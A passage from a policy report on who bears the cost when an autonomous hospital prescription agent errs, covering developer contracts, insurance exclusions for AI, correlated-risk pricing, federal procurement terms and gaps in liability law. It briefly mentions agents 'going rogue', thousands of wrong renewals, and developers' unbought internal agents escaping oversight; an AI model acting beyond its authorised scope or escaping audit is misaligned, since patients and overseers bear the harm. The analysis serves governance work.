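Ten years matches the period in which an injured person can generally bring a claim under the new EU rules. Ninety days gives the hospital time for the 75-day shadow trial described earlier. When the developer has to fix a security hole immediately, pharmacists should approve every renewal until the hospital has tested the new version.

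The contract also determines who ends up paying. Under the new EU rules, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient, but it may be able to limit what it owes the hospital. If a court orders the hospital to pay a patient €500,000 for negligence, and the contract caps the developer's share at €100,000, the hospital loses at least €400,000 even if the model was the main cause of the injury.

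A single hospital may have to accept the developer's standard terms. Fifty hospitals buying together would have a better chance of changing them.

### What insurers cover and exclude

For years, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for AI-related losses they had never priced. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

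The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The definition includes models that produce text or code, so it would almost certainly include the model behind the prescription agent. Lyons expects disputes over how far such exclusions reach. If a pharmacist approves a wrong draft, for example, an insurer could argue that the injury still arose out of AI, so human approval might not restore the hospital's cover.

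More insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too. The market has no clear standard yet, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that policies that don't mention AI could also lead to disputes.

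Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of adding exclusions. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is less clear when there is no attacker or break-in. The prescription agent has permission to use the prescribing software, so a thousand wrong renewals might not count as a cyber incident.

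Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialised cover for problems such as a model that performs worse than expected or produces false information. But some insurers are discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations, and for costly decisions by an agent that is working as designed. Those are two of the main risks for a hospital whose agent acts alone. The hospital should describe the agent to its insurer and get written confirmation of what the policy covers before deploying it.

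### Why insurers struggle to set a price

An insurer normally estimates future losses from past claims, but there are few past claims for autonomous AI. Suppose an insurer has covered an AI agent at each of 100 hospitals for a year without a claim. If the hospitals' risks were independent, the rule of three would put the yearly chance of a claim at each hospital below about 3 percent. With an average claim of $2 million, the expected cost per hospital could range from almost nothing to $60,000 a year.

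If all 100 hospitals use the same model, the insurer knows even less, because a clean year is then closer to one observation than to 100. That record ends when the developer releases a new model.

When many customers rely on the same model, an insurer can also go bankrupt even if it has set the right average price. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each pay $20,000 a year to insure against a 1 percent chance of a $2 million loss, so the insurer collects $20 million. If the hospitals' risks are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will very rarely owe more than $50 million, the cost of 25 claims. If a single fault in a shared model would affect every hospital at once, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $2 billion.

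*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues) proposed that automated systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder and undergo independent audits, which would give insurers data for pricing. It also recommended collecting near misses, which are much more common than injuries. If the hospital's automatic checks stop 300 wrong renewals a year, an insurer can learn something about the agent's risk without waiting for a patient to get hurt.

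In principle, an insurer could also require volume limits, withdrawal triggers and regular drills, and lower its premiums in return. But Sasha Romanosky, a RAND researcher quoted by Claims Journal, says AI companies are still discovering which security controls they need to contain autonomous models. It is difficult to set a discount for a precaution if nobody knows how much it reduces the risk.

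### What public buyers ask for

US federal agencies buy a lot of software, and they can reject a system before it harms anyone. A White House purchasing memorandum from April 2025, issued with the memorandum on high-impact uses, sets terms for most civilian AI contracts. Suppliers may not train commercial models on agencies' non-public data without consent. Agencies must protect their ability to switch suppliers and, for high-impact uses, to monitor and evaluate the system. They are also instructed to seek notice before a supplier adds new AI features.

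A second memorandum, from December 2025, covers large language models and requires agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum's purpose is to make models truthful and politically neutral, so a supplier could provide all of this without saying how often its agent makes a dangerous mistake.

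Neither memorandum requires interpretability evidence. The executive order behind the second directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The EU's voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers provide for audits and for explanations to people affected by a decision, but not for interpretability evidence.

A public buyer could start by asking each bidder which white-box checks it ran, on which version, and how often those checks found deliberately planted problems. A bidder that ran no checks could say so, and agencies would learn whether the evidence is good enough to affect a purchase. For now, this seems more practical than the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to add a cost for opacity to each bid, because nobody has to put a price on opacity.

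Buyers sometimes want looser conditions. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US defence department used its purchasing power to try to remove the company's restrictions.

### Where these routes fail

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $500 million to cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The precaution would prevent $800 million of expected harm, so society would want the developer to take it. But even if courts always held the developer liable for the full harm, it could lose at most $10 billion. The precaution would therefore save it only $80 million in expected losses, much less than the $500 million it costs.

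Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover a loss that large, and some are already considering excluding widespread failures. The EU directive lets countries compensate victims of insolvent manufacturers through special funds, but these funds deter developers only if developers pay into them according to the risk they create.

Other harms are too hard to trace. Suppose 40 of a hospital network's patients normally develop kidney damage each year, and the number rises to 60 after the network introduces an agent. The agent has probably harmed about 20 people, but nobody knows which. The chance that it harmed any one of the 60 is only about one in three, so a court that requires each patient to show that the agent probably caused their illness could reject every claim. The EU's presumption for difficult cases may not help, because the patient still has to show that a causal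 link is likely.

Compensation also comes late. A patient injured in 2027 might not discover the cause until 2029 and could wait several more years for a judgment. By then, the developer would have replaced the model many times. The threat of a judgment can still make developers careful, but only if they expect victims to discover the cause and win in court.

Purchasing conditions apply before any harm occurs, but only to systems that somebody buys. No customer sets terms for the agents a developer uses internally. Unless a regulator sets terms, the developer may not have to answer for those agents until they have harmed somebody outside the company.
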